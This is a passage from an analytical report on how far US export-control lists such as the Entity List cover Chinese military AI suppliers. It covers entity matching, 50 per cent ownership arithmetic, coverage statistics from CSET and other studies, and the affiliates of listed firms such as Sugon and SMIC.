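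Addresses help in step 4. In its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), BIS tells exporters to treat "Suite 3, 4/F" and "Room 03, 4th Floor" at one street number as the same place, and to check officers, business activities and contact details when a name nearly matches. It wants exporters to assume that two addresses match unless they are confident the addresses differ.

That default suits an exporter, who loses one sale by being too careful. An auditor who copied it would report enforcement gaps that do not exist and leave some unlisted suppliers out of the count of list gaps. An auditor does better to keep a third category, "unresolved", and publish its size. A shared address supports a match, but a different address is only weak evidence against one, as the defence university's four extra addresses show.

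### The Unified Social Credit Code

Chinese authorities introduced the 18-character Unified Social Credit Code in 2015 to replace several older numbers. The first character shows the type of authority that registered the organisation, and the second shows the type of organisation. The next six show where it registered, and the nine after that identify the organisation itself. The last is a check character calculated from the other 17.

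The code stays the same when a company changes its name, so it links a supplier's 2021 award to one it won in 2025 under a new name. Software also compares codes differently from names. *How Does the Search Work*, a help page from the screening company Castellum.ai, explains that an identifier scores either 0 or 100, because it has no nicknames or alternative spellings. Allowing one wrong character in a six-character identifier would admit at least 210 alternatives. The Chinese code includes a check character, so changing any single character makes the code invalid. If a code is one character away from a listed company's and fails the check, it is a typing error and not another firm's valid code.

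The Entity List does not print these codes, so somebody has to attach a code to each Chinese entry once, by matching names and addresses as just described. After that, checking a new supplier is exact and quick. But a wrong code will produce the same false match in every later record, and the match will look like hard evidence because the two codes are identical. Data companies such as WireScreen sell registries with this work already done, but their matching is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the judgement behind a vendor's "listed" flag.

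A different code also doesn't prove that a supplier is outside the list. A Chinese company's branch offices have their own codes, yet BIS treats a branch as part of the listed company because it is not a separate legal person. A subsidiary also has its own code, but its parent's listing does not cover it while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Companies registered in Hong Kong or Singapore have local registration numbers instead, so the code doesn't help trace intermediaries outside mainland China. If the owners dissolve a company and register another, the new company gets a new code.

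### Ownership as a graph

Even if the matching is sound and the supplier is on neither list, the corporate registry can still show who owns it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, awarded a contract for four A100s to a little-known company called Unigroup Guoxin. C4ADS used corporate records to identify the supplier as a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology conglomerate, which the award notice alone would not have shown. C4ADS also found that the firm was not an authorised Nvidia distributor in June 2026.

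Investigators treat such records as a graph. Each company or person is a point, and each shareholding is an arrow from the owner to the company, labelled with a percentage. To trace ownership, investigators follow the arrows backwards from the supplier until they reach a person, a state body or a listed organisation. The graph grows quickly because a supplier may have a dozen shareholders, each with shareholders of its own.

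The labels are less reliable than they look because the ownership records behind them are incomplete. For an ordinary limited company, the Chinese registry records the shareholders and their stakes. For a company limited by shares, it records the founders but doesn't have to record later transfers. Some shareholders are partnerships or foreign companies whose own owners are hard to find. A person can also control a company by contract without holding any shares, and the ownership graph doesn't show that control.

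### The 50 per cent test

The Affiliates Rule turns the graph into a yes or no. It has no force during the suspension, but it is still the natural yardstick for an auditor, because it identifies the unlisted firms that the lists would reach if the rule returned. For any company X, the test is:

S(X) = the sum of the percentages of X held by covered owners

The rule covers X if S(X) is at least 50 per cent.

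"Covered owners" are the organisations on the lists, plus any unlisted company that meets the test. The calculation starts with the listed organisations, adds every company in which they jointly hold half or more, then repeats with the larger group until no new company qualifies. Stakes held by owners on different lists are added together. For example, the rule would cover a company owned 30 per cent by a party on the Entity List and 20 per cent by one on the Military End User List, according to *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025), a guide by the law firm Davis Polk.

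BIS gives an example in the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025). Listed company A owns 35 per cent of C, listed company B owns 15 per cent of C, and C owns 50 per cent of D. Neither C nor D is on a list. A and B together own 50 per cent of C, so the rule covers C. C then counts as a covered owner, so the rule also covers D because C owns 50 per cent of it.

Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, calls the step from C to D the "reset". The calculation starts again at each level, so C's stake in D counts in full. Multiplying along the chain is more intuitive, but it gives A and B together 50% × 50% = 25% of D, and an auditor who used this method would conclude that D was well below the threshold.

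If B then sells one percentage point of C to an unlisted investor, listed owners hold only 49 per cent of C and the rule no longer covers it. C's stake in D stops counting, so the rule no longer covers D either. Davis Polk describes a starker case under OFAC's older version of the rule. Company P is listed and owns 49 per cent of company Q and 40 per cent of company R, and Q owns the other 60 per cent of R. Because P's stake in Q is one point below the 50 per cent threshold, OFAC disregards Q's stake in R and counts only the 40 per cent that P holds directly. P's economic share of R is 40% + (49% × 60%), or about 69 per cent.

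| Company | Stake held by covered owners | Does the rule cover it? | Listed owners' share by multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, with B at 15% | 35% + 15% = 50% | Yes | 50% |
| D, with B at 15% | 50% | Yes | 25% |
| C, with B at 14% | 35% + 14% = 49% | No | 49% |
| D, with B at 14% | 0% | No | 24.5% |
| Q | 49% | No | 49% |
| R | 40% | No, on OFAC's reading | 69.4% |

So the rule would cover D, in which listed companies hold a quarter of the economic interest, but not R, in which they hold more than two-thirds. BIS has not confirmed the result for R. Davis Polk expects BIS to follow OFAC, since BIS adopted OFAC's standard and has accepted the reset. OFAC counts indirect ownership only through entities that blocked persons own 50 per cent or more, so a 49 per cent link is not counted at all.

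A covered company is also subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its owners. In BIS's example, A needs a licence for everything, with a presumption of denial, while B needs one for fewer goods and gets case-by-case review. C and D are subject to A's terms, and would be even if A held 15 per cent and B held 35 per cent.

The 50 per cent rule covers a listed firm's subsidiaries but not its unlisted parent or that parent's other subsidiaries. It also does not cover a company whose only military owners are unlisted, unless the company is itself a military end user. An auditor who finds that an unlisted PLA institute owns a supplier has found something important, but that ownership alone does not bring the supplier under the rule.

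When some ownership percentages are missing, an auditor can only report a range. If listed firms hold 40 per cent of a supplier and a partnership with undisclosed members holds another 20, the listed firms' total stake is between 40 and 60 per cent, and the auditor has no basis for counting the supplier as covered or not covered. An exporter who knows of a listed owner but cannot establish the stake would have to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exception.

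BIS expects exporters to get help from vendors that already do this ownership analysis for OFAC's rule. Kharon and WireScreen sell such analysis, so they gain from any rule that makes a name search insufficient. Anyone can check the arithmetic in the Federal Register, but the ownership percentages used in it come from the vendor's data.

### How CSET assigned suppliers to parents

McFaul and colleagues grouped subsidiaries under their parent companies when counting the PLA's AI suppliers, because otherwise a state conglomerate that won contracts through twenty subsidiaries would look like twenty small suppliers. For each firm that had won at least two contracts, they looked for a named parent on its website, supplemented this with registry data, and credited the firm's contracts to any parent they found. They did not calculate ownership percentages.

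The award notices McFaul and colleagues studied contained 1,747 separate winners, of which 439 had won at least twice. After they attributed subsidiaries' contracts to parent companies, there were 338 repeat winners, 23 per cent fewer. For instance, if one subsidiary has three contracts and its sister has two, the two count as one repeat winner with five contracts.

To find companies they had missed, McFaul and colleagues then looked more closely at any firm with a single contract whose name began with the same four characters as one of the 338. In many Chinese company names, the first four characters are the city and a two-character trade name, so this method finds affiliates registered in the same city. It misses affiliates in other cities, whose names start differently, and it can match unrelated companies. For example, China Electronics Technology Group and China Electronics Corporation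 are separate state conglomerates whose Chinese names begin with the same four characters. They used the prefix only to decide which firms to research, so a coincidental match added some reading time. Treating the prefix as proof of common ownership would have created false ownership links.

The approach depends on what companies choose to publish. A firm that doesn't disclose its parent is counted as independent, and McFaul and colleagues accept that many such firms almost certainly have ties to the state. They also recorded firms that said they had "originated from" an institution as well as those that belonged to one, so a university spin-off could count as the university's even if the university now held only 5 per cent. Their total of 338 is therefore a reasonable count of supplier groups, but it doesn't show which firms the Affiliates Rule would cover. An auditor calculating list coverage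 has to choose one definition of affiliation and use it throughout.

### Links without shares

Two companies sometimes behave like one even though the graph shows no connection between them. The Affiliates Rule treats a significant minority stake or overlapping board members as a red flag, a warning sign that an exporter has to look into. Investigators also look for other traces that two firms share. None of these counts towards the 50 per cent threshold.

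Telephone numbers and email addresses come from companies' registration papers and annual filings. They are better evidence of a link between companies when few other firms use them. If only two companies in the registry give a certain mobile number, the same person very probably handles both. If three hundred give it, the number almost certainly belongs to an agent who files paperwork for small businesses, and the match is worthless as evidence. Readers therefore can't judge a shared number unless the investigator also reports how many firms use it.

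A shared address can also link two companies, but it is more likely to be a coincidence. Office towers, science parks and start-up incubators house hundreds of unrelated firms, so a shared building is weak evidence of a link. A shared room is better evidence, though some landlords rent out one room as a registered address to many companies. BIS treats a shared address as a red flag and asks exporters to check that the other company is not the listed firm itself. It has also put some addresses themselves on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule does not cover subsidiaries of unlisted companies at those addresses, partly because corporate secretarial firms operate there and a parent company may only be registered there.

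Website registrations are usually stronger evidence. Operators of websites hosted in mainland China must register with the authorities, and the public record gives the operator's name and a filing number. If two companies' sites are under the same number, they had the same registered operator at the time of the filing. The date matters because a firm may sell a business and leave the old filing in place. Outside this system, privacy services often hide the owner of a domain name, and a shared web host is not evidence that two companies are connected.

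An engineer named as an inventor on the patents of two firms may work for both, but may also have changed jobs or taken part in a joint project between a company and a university, which is common in China. Hundreds of thousands of people are called Zhang Wei, and a reader can't tell from a published patent which one is the inventor, so one shared name is weak evidence. If four engineers appear together on one firm's patents and then, a year later, on a new firm's, that is hard to explain unless a team moved. Even then, the patents show where the staff went but not who owns the new firm.

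Several weak signs that two companies are linked can together make a good case if the signs are independent. A shared phone number and a shared address may both come from the same filing agent, and then they count as only one sign. A shared group of inventors doesn't come from a filing agent, so it adds separate evidence to a shared phone number.

WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) applies this kind of evidence to 54 procurement records from Tsinghua University. It uses ownership, management and shared identifiers to find companies that never appear in the notices. WireScreen's announcement says that these companies "may participate" in the supply chain, and that the report draws no conclusion about deliveries or how the suppliers got the chips. That wording is suitably careful, but WireScreen has a commercial incentive to map more companies because a larger map better advertises its platform.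 Each link therefore needs its own evidence before a company is counted as part of a network.

Links of this kind can still matter in law. According to the BIS FAQs, an unlisted company is probably breaking the rules, whoever owns it, if it acts as an agent, front or shell for a listed company to get goods that the listed company could not. The committee that decides on listings can also add a firm below the 50 per cent ownership threshold if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to see a risk to national security. A shared phone number would hardly be enough on its own, but together with a shared team and a contract at a listed institute, it could give officials a reason to investigate.

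## How many of the military's AI suppliers are on the lists

After matching suppliers to the lists, an auditor can calculate list coverage, the share of a defined group that is on a given list. The group here is the organisations that win AI-related contracts from the PLA and China's state-owned arms companies. Researchers have counted them several times since 2021, and each time most were missing from American lists. The size of the gap depends a good deal on what the auditor counts.

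### Counting suppliers and counting contracts

Coverage by number is the count of listed suppliers divided by the count of all suppliers. Coverage by contracts or by value divides what listed suppliers won by what all suppliers won. One formula gives all three:

Coverage = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

L is 1 if a supplier is on the list and 0 otherwise, and w is the supplier's weight. Setting w to 1 for every supplier gives coverage by number of suppliers. Setting it to the number of contracts each supplier won gives coverage by contracts, and setting it to their total price gives coverage by contract value.

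In an invented example, ten companies share 30 contracts worth $75 million. A state-owned conglomerate holds 12 of them, worth $60 million, and nine small firms hold the other 18, worth $15 million.

| Who is on the list | Coverage by number | By contracts | By value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the conglomerate | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Only the nine small firms | 90% | 60% | 20% |

Contract value is the more useful first measure for concerns about the PLA's large programmes. For chip controls, the number of suppliers matters even when their contracts are small, because a single unlisted firm with a $50,000 contract can buy chips that a listed conglomerate can't.

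A coverage figure also needs a date. Beijing Institute of Technology won three AI-related contracts between April and November 2020 and was added to the Entity List that December, according to The Wire China. It was therefore unlisted when it won the contracts but had been listed by the time CSET published its study of them in 2021.

### Twenty-two of 273

That study, CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, began with 18,354 public contract awards from 2020. A search of contract names for 14 words, such as those for "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", narrowed these to 523. The researchers read them and removed 180 with no clear link to AI, including some for intelligent welding systems. Of the 343 that remained, 331 name a supplier, for a total of 273 different suppliers.

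Twenty-two of the 273 suppliers, or 8 per cent, were on at least one of three American lists: the Entity List; the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, whose securities Americans may not trade; and the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, usually called the 1260H List after the section of the law that requires it. The Treasury and Defense Department lists do not require exporters to get a licence.

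The figure for the Entity List alone is therefore a little lower. *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, a 2021 Politico essay by the study's lead author, Ryan Fedasiuk, puts it at less than 8 per cent. The study also does not quite measure coverage by export control lists, because CSET left out the Military End User List, which BIS had first published in December 2020. Counting suppliers with a listed parent raised each list's coverage to between about 9 and 16.5 per cent.

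CSET did not calculate the share of contracts held by listed suppliers, but its totals set an upper limit. If each contract had one supplier, the 273 suppliers would each have won at least one of the 331 contracts, leaving 58 repeat awards. If all 58 had gone to the 22 listed suppliers, those suppliers would have held 80 contracts, or 24 per cent. The actual share was probably well below that, since several of the most frequent winners were private firms.

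Private companies made up 166 of the 273 suppliers. Of these, 108 had been founded since 2010 and 63 since 2015, and most had fewer than 50 employees. Lists are badly suited to such firms. According to Fedasiuk's essay, adding a name took months of planning, and seven BIS officers reviewed every application to sell to listed parties. CSET put the number of Chinese companies licensed to supply the PLA in the tens of thousands, so nobody could have expected the lists to cover close to 100 per cent of suppliers.

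The 273 suppliers also include firms that few officials would want to list. CSET counted intelligent weather monitoring and intelligent power distribution as AI-related. The biggest buyer, with 82 contracts, was China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of rockets and missiles that is not part of the PLA. Some of the "PLA suppliers" had sold only to a state company, which is a weaker connection, although CASC is hardly a civilian customer.

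### Seven chip vendors

*Silicon Twist*, CSET's 2022 study, identified seven vendors from its 24 chip contracts, and none of them was on any American list of restricted end users.

Seven vendors is a small sample, though. If 8 per cent of all the PLA's chip vendors had been listed, a random seven would still include no listed firm 56 per cent of the time (0.92⁷ ≈ 0.56). Coverage would have to exceed about 35 per cent before the chance of finding none fell below one in twenty. The vendors were also not drawn at random. The study is good evidence that the lists did not cover most chip vendors in 2020, but it can't show that they covered chip vendors less well than AI suppliers in general.

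Some of these businesses operated openly. According to Fedasiuk's essay, one company that won a contract to supply chips to the PLA's Strategic Support Force had bought a web domain that combined Nvidia's name with "GPU".

CSET proposed controls based on the chips' technical features instead of recommending that BIS add the missing vendors. It also pointed out that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies that buy American chips themselves. A list of every chip vendor would miss those chips.

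The only larger count of chip suppliers comes from a vendor, WireScreen, whose 2026 report traces 374 firms around twenty PLA purchases, from publicly traded national IT companies to firms with one employee. The announcement of the report does not give the number on the Entity List, though WireScreen's platform shows customers which firms are on it. The 374 firms are a "commercial ecosystem" that WireScreen mapped behind the purchases, so some may never have sold the PLA anything. The share of them on the Entity List would therefore cover suppliers' associates as well as suppliers.

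### The suppliers of 2023 and 2024

In the most recent broad count, McFaul and colleagues identified 1,560 winners in 2,857 award notices, including 338 with at least two contracts. They call 243 of these repeat winners nontraditional vendors, meaning firms that do not report any state ownership.

The paper on the newer dataset gives no exact coverage percentage. It reports that the "vast majority" of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the dataset are not subject to US sanctions, and that most of the suppliers face no US sanctions or trade restrictions. Any 8 per cent figure attached to this dataset is the 2021 figure.

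The totals show how much the choice of measure matters. The table covers the 338 repeat winners. The number of contracts it gives for state-owned enterprises is an estimate based on those contracts' total value, their average value and the share without a price.

| Type of repeat winner | Suppliers | Contracts | Value, where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | about 410 (26%) | $242.9 million (63%) |
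| Research institutions | 55 (16%) | 423 (26%) | $43.4 million (11%) |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 (72%) | 764 (48%) | $100.8 million (26%) |

A list naming all 40 state-owned groups and nobody else would cover 12 per cent of repeat winners and 63 per cent of the contract value, so both defenders and critics of the lists could cite an accurate figure in their favour. Calculations by value understate what universities sell, because 36 per cent of contracts with research institutions lack a price, compared with 21 per cent of those with state-owned enterprises.

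The listed suppliers named in the study won 130 contracts, or 4.6 per cent of the total. The Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry, are all on the Entity List and won 114 of these contracts, although a few may belong to separately registered affiliates. Two listed institutes of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics conglomerate, won 12, and the listed Shenyang Institute of Automation won four. The true share is surely higher, because the study names only some of the listed suppliers.

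The awards are also concentrated, which affects how much a longer list could achieve.

| Suppliers by contracts won | Names | Share of all contracts | Contracts per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 25 most successful | 25 | 23% | about 26 |
| Others with three or more | 149 | 22% | about 4 |
| Exactly two | 164 | 11% | 2 |
| One | 1,222 | 43% | 1 |

Listing the top 25 suppliers would cover nearly a quarter of the contracts. Reaching half would take roughly 245 names, and each name after that would add one or two contracts. The biggest suppliers are also the most likely to be on a list already, since eleven of the top fifteen are state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to defence. These figures make the lists look slightly more effective than they are, because each of the 25 may be a whole group. For example, 44 separate affiliates of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appear as bidders,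 and BIS lists the Academy's institutes one by one.

The 2021 and 2025 studies don't show a reliable trend when compared, because they define AI differently and because McFaul and colleagues merged subsidiaries into parents before counting, which CSET's earlier team did not. The lists have also changed, and nobody has published a recount. In the month that the 2025 study appeared, the Commerce Department added a range of Chinese technology firms that it accused of working with the PLA, according to *Commerce Department Targets Chinese Firms Engaged in Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

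### Universities on an Australian tracker

Universities can also be checked against the China Defence Universities Tracker, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research organisation in Canberra. The tracker rates more than 150 Chinese institutions by the risk that working with them would help the PLA. McFaul and colleagues checked it for the 51 universities that had won at least two AI-related contracts.

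| Rating on the tracker | Universities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high risk | 29 | 57% |
| Medium or low risk | 14 | 27% |
| Not on the tracker | 8 | 16% |

The tracker includes 43 of the 51, or 84 per cent. The 51 include the Seven Sons, which are all on the Entity List, so at least seven are listed there. The tracker can be broad because a rating has no legal effect and needs no vote by several departments. The institute also looked for defence ties of every kind, including joint laboratories and security clearances. It classes 21 of the 29 high-risk universities as civilian.

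Among the other 22 is East China Normal University, which the tracker rates as low risk. It won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned platforms interpret their surroundings as they navigate. Beijing University of Technology, which isn't on the tracker, won three, including one for a hardware prototype that lets swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together. The procurement records show military work by universities that the tracker, a careful survey of public ties, had rated low risk or missed. The tracker dates from 2019, and the institute announced an update in August 2025, so some of these ratings may have been out of date.

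### Other American lists, and other countries'

A supplier missing from one American list may be on another, because agencies drew up the lists for different purposes. *The "China Threat" Lists Hadn't Been Talking*, Lowe's 2026 paper for the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compares more than a dozen lists, five of which are relevant to PLA suppliers.

| List | What it restricts | Why a PLA supplier may be absent |
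|---|---|---|
| Entity List (BIS) | Exports to the listed party | BIS has not acted |
| Military End User List (BIS) | Exports of certain goods | The list is only illustrative |
| 1260H List (Defense Department) | The department's own purchases | The firm does no business in the United States |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List (Treasury) | Trading in the firm's securities | The firm has no traded securities, so a listing would do little |
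| Section 1286 List (Defense Department) | Research the department funds | The list is for universities and research institutes |

The 1260H List has grown the most recently, as the title of WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) suggests. The law allows a company to be listed only if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States, so a thirty-person software firm in Xi'an that sells only to the PLA would not qualify. The list does include Alibaba, Tencent and the carmaker BYD, and Lowe contrasts this range with the Military End User List's narrower focus on traditional state-owned firms. Combining the two lists would therefore raise a coverage figure less than their length implies.

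The June 2026 notice adds a short justification for each company. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), these justifications identify ownership by or affiliation with bodies such as the PLA and the ministry that oversees the Seven Sons. An award notice is evidence of a sale, and a company could win twenty PLA contracts without having any of these affiliations.

Comparisons between lists go out of date quickly and sometimes contain mistakes. Lowe's main example of a mismatch is the memory-chip maker YMTC, which he describes as on the Entity List since 2022 but absent from the 1260H List. DLA Piper reports that the June 2026 update kept YMTC on the 1260H List. An auditor should check a company's status in the Federal Register notice and record the date. For older data, the Wisconsin Project's 2021 *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment* has a searchable table of Chinese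 military companies. It shows the lists each company was on and, where available, its Chinese name, which saves much of the matching work.

Congress has noticed the mismatches. A December 2025 law on outbound investment gave the Treasury 365 days to set up a process in which four departments share data and consider whether firms on the Entity List, the Military End User List or the 1260H List should also face investment limits. Lowe hopes this could lead to a shared procedure for adding and removing names.

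CSET compared the suppliers it identified only with American lists and the Australian tracker, so there are no comparable coverage figures for other governments' lists. Figures for Taiwan's list would be the most useful, since TSMC makes most of the chips there and Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its export control list in June 2025. Japan's trade ministry publishes a list of foreign end users that grew out of concern about weapons of mass destruction. The European Union has named Chinese companies for helping Russia's war effort, regardless of whether they supply the PLA. Britain relies mainly on a general control on military end use. Low coverage under any of these measures would partly reflect the measure's purpose.

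### When an unlisted supplier is a list gap

An unlisted supplier is a list gap only if there are grounds for listing it, and a contract with the PLA does not always provide them. The Entity List is for parties whose activities run against American national security or foreign policy interests. Selling to the PLA is not enough by itself, since that standard would also cover the PLA's caterers. Low coverage is therefore not a count of BIS's mistakes, though it is often read as one. If 92 per cent of suppliers are unlisted, BIS has not necessarily missed 92 per cent of them.

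The Wire China found that at least 23 of the roughly 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids since 2022 from buyers with military ties, mostly universities on the Entity List. A rule of listing every supplier to a sensitive buyer would therefore blacklist about a fifth of Nvidia's Chinese partners. The average contract was worth around $250,000, and the records don't show that every deal involved Nvidia products. Some of the sales could also have been legal, because a Chinese firm may sell a listed university an Nvidia product that was made outside the United States, falls below the performance thresholds and contains few controlled parts. CSET estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China.

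One of the 23, Shanghai Pusai Electronics, reported 13 employees in 2024. That year it won a 90,000-yuan (about $12,500) contract to supply a computer workstation to a unit of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Those facts alone would not justify listing it. However, the company said on its website in 2025 that it made AI servers compatible with A100 and H100 chips, both of which were subject to export controls. That doesn't prove it had any of the chips, but it gives BIS a better reason to make enquiries than the workstation contract does.

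The word "supplier" can also mislead when the PLA buys ordinary commercial products. McFaul and Bresnick found notices asking for DJI drones, Unitree's robot dogs and iFlytek's algorithms. A reseller may have filled these orders without the manufacturer knowing who the customer was. No sale is needed for AI models that anyone can download. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s to run DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models could have downloaded the models without contacting either company, so its notice is weak evidence that either one dealt with the PLA.

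Repeated work on military systems is much stronger evidence. Xi'an Lyncon, which claims to make military drones that fly in swarms, sold several drones and simulation systems to the Strategic Support Force in 2020 for use in or near Lhasa, according to CSET. It won three more AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. Sichuan Tengden won six in those two years and has sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system. If a firm like these is missing from the Entity List, an auditor has good grounds to call its absence a gap, whatever its contracts are worth.

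Contract titles help separate such cases from routine supply. PIESAT, a satellite and software company traded in Shanghai, won an award for a drone training simulator worth $222,111 and another for analysing marine environment data. The simulator is plainly military. The marine project might serve submarine operations or weather forecasts, and its title doesn't show which.

Requiring at least two contracts cuts the candidates from 1,560 to 338, before the auditor removes those already on a list, and excludes most of the trivial sales. But this threshold suits firms that develop systems better than firms that import components, because an importer can matter after a single deal. CSET gives the example of Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which won a contract in August 2020 to supply intelligent sensor equipment to CASC. A business directory describes it as mainly a distributor of imported instruments,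 including those of the American makers Agilent and Fluke. It was on none of the American lists when CSET published. One contract is weak evidence of military work, but the company could well have been buying from an American exporter, in which case a listing would have restricted those sales. Listing a software firm that buys nothing from abroad would be mostly symbolic.

The history of Sitonholy, a reseller in Tianjin, supports including such firms in an audit. In 2022 it won a contract worth 780,000 yuan, about $117,000, to supply data-processing accelerators to a PLA cyber unit in Guangdong, according to The Wire China. It was then an "elite partner" of Nvidia. In 2024 BIS added it and three other companies to the Entity List for allegedly helping China's military to acquire AI chips, as Che reported in the South China Morning Post. The contract was on the public record about two years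 before the listing, but an auditor who required two contracts could have excluded the company. This is a single case, chosen after BIS had acted, and there is no published count of similar resellers that BIS examined and decided not to list.

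## Subsidiaries and successors of listed companies

Some of the unlisted suppliers in Chinese procurement records are subsidiaries of companies that BIS listed years ago. Others are successors, firms that a listed company's former managers founded or bought and that carry on much the same business. Both can often buy American goods that the listed company can't, because the Entity List applies to the legal entities it names and, for now, doesn't extend to companies they own.

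### The legally distinct standard

An Entity List entry covers the named company and any part of it in the same country that is not "legally distinct" from it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in the Affiliates Rule. This includes branches, even those that trade under another name. The entry does not cover a subsidiary, even a wholly owned one, because a subsidiary is a separate legal entity. An exporter may sell to the subsidiary on the same terms as to any other unlisted Chinese firm, unless BIS has listed it separately or it is acting as a front for its parent.

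BIS gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. Because an entry is limited to one country, the Chinese entry does not apply to the Malaysian office unless BIS has listed that office too, or there is information that the goods are going on to the listed company.

Suppose a listed institute's wholly owned but unlisted subsidiary buys American network equipment that unlisted buyers in China may buy without a licence. The subsidiary's absence from the list may be a list gap, but the purchase is lawful, so there is no enforcement gap. If the subsidiary then hands the equipment to the institute, there is an enforcement gap, but an award notice won't usually show the handover.

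For advanced AI chips the standard matters less, because the product rules apply to every buyer in China. The rules were weaker for overseas subsidiaries. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reported that officials feared Chinese companies had legally bought servers with Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. The BIS guidance of May 2026 addresses this by basing the rules on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, whether or not the parent is listed. Being unlisted still helps a subsidiary buy hardware below the performance thresholds. It may also help with the H200, because listed parties aren't eligible for case-by-case review.

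For years BIS dealt with subsidiaries by naming them individually. When it listed Sugon in 2019, it also listed Higon, which was majority-owned by Sugon, and Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, which was majority-owned by Higon. It listed a third firm, Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics, because Higon owned a "substantial" share of it, according to Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List*. If BIS had listed only Sugon, exporters could have kept supplying the other three.

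### Estimates of the number of affiliates

In October 2025, WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese firms at least half-owned by the approximately 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. That averages about fifteen firms per listed party, but only about a third of the listed companies have an active majority-owned subsidiary, so about 430 companies account for all the active subsidiaries.

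The total also includes firms that have closed or lost their registration. A closed firm can't buy chips, so an exporter or a regulator would want the number still active, which WireScreen's announcement does not give. The two figures also differ slightly in scope, because WireScreen counted firms that belong to parties on some other restricted lists, while the 1,300 are all on the Entity List.

Shortly before BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, Kharon (2025) reported that all 3,396 parties then on the Entity List together had "thousands" of affiliates in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Most were in Russia and China, but hundreds were in trading and financial centres such as Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. *BIS50*, a set of case studies by Sayari, a Washington company that sells corporate and trade data, puts the number of affiliates worldwide in the "tens of thousands".

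All three companies sell the ownership data that an exporter would need to find these affiliates, so they benefit from reporting large numbers. WireScreen's announcement recommends that compliance teams use "comprehensive, timestamped chain-of-ownership analysis", which it sells, and Sayari's case studies end with an advertisement for a screening product built for the rule. None of the three provides the list behind its total, so an outsider can't see why the totals differ. The evidence supports saying that there are thousands of affiliates and that most exporters would not recognise them by name, but it doesn't support a figure of twenty thousand active Chinese buyers.

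Latamfiberhome, a fibre-optic cable company in Ecuador, does not indicate a foreign owner in its name or on its English website. But Ecuadorian corporate records show that 51 per cent of it belongs to Fiberhome, a Chinese firm that BIS listed in 2020 over surveillance in Xinjiang. Sayari also describes Harxon, a maker of satellite communications equipment in Shenzhen. Its majority owner is Beijing BDStar Navigation, which BIS listed in May 2024 for its part in the balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. BDStar also holds majority stakes in more than a dozen other Chinese firms.

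### Huawei and SMIC

Huawei, the telecommunications and chip company, shows how much work it takes to list affiliates one by one. BIS added more than 140 Huawei affiliates between 2019 and mid-2025, according to The Wire China. Huawei also had more than 120 overseas subsidiaries, many of them still unlisted. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC together had more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries that a 50 per cent rule could affect, according to The Wire China's count using data from its sister company, WireScreen.

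SMIC's case shows how listings can lag behind the creation of new subsidiaries. BIS listed the company and ten of its subsidiaries in December 2020, and two more subsidiaries in 2024. Days before the 2020 listing, SMIC had incorporated a company with $5 billion in registered capital, and by 2024 it had incorporated two more with a combined $10.5 billion. These three were among its largest subsidiaries by capital, but none was on the list in mid-2025.

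The dates look suspicious but don't prove that SMIC created the companies to avoid the list. An expanding chipmaker may well set up new companies for new plants. The motive makes little difference for export controls, since a firm that didn't exist in December 2020 could not have been on that month's list.

### Sugon, Nettrix and Changkuai

The ties are harder to trace when the listed company does not own a majority of the other firm. Sugon held 30 per cent of Suma Technology, a Chinese computer manufacturer, and sold the stake after its own listing in June 2019, according to Asia Times, a Hong Kong news site. In the same year, former Sugon executives founded Nettrix, which also makes servers.

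BIS listed both in March 2025. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives two reasons: the firms had helped develop Chinese exascale supercomputers (machines that do at least a billion billion calculations a second) and had provided "significant manufacturing capabilities to Sugon". Neither reason depends on shareholdings. BIS listed Nettrix nearly six years after Sugon, although Asia Times found the links between the companies' senior staff easy to trace.

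A third firm may be following the same path. Changkuai Computing Information Industry, which gives 2023 as its founding date, markets servers and appears in Nvidia's partner directory. In July 2026 The Wire China reported three links between it and the Sugon group:

- The website filing number that Changkuai displays belongs to Hygon, the listed chip company whose name BIS spelled "Higon" in 2019. Sugon is Hygon's largest shareholder.
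- Changkuai had applied for ten patents since August 2025, and all ten name the same three inventors. The three names also appear on patents from Sugon and from Nettrix.
- Changkuai and Nettrix describe their servers in almost identical words.

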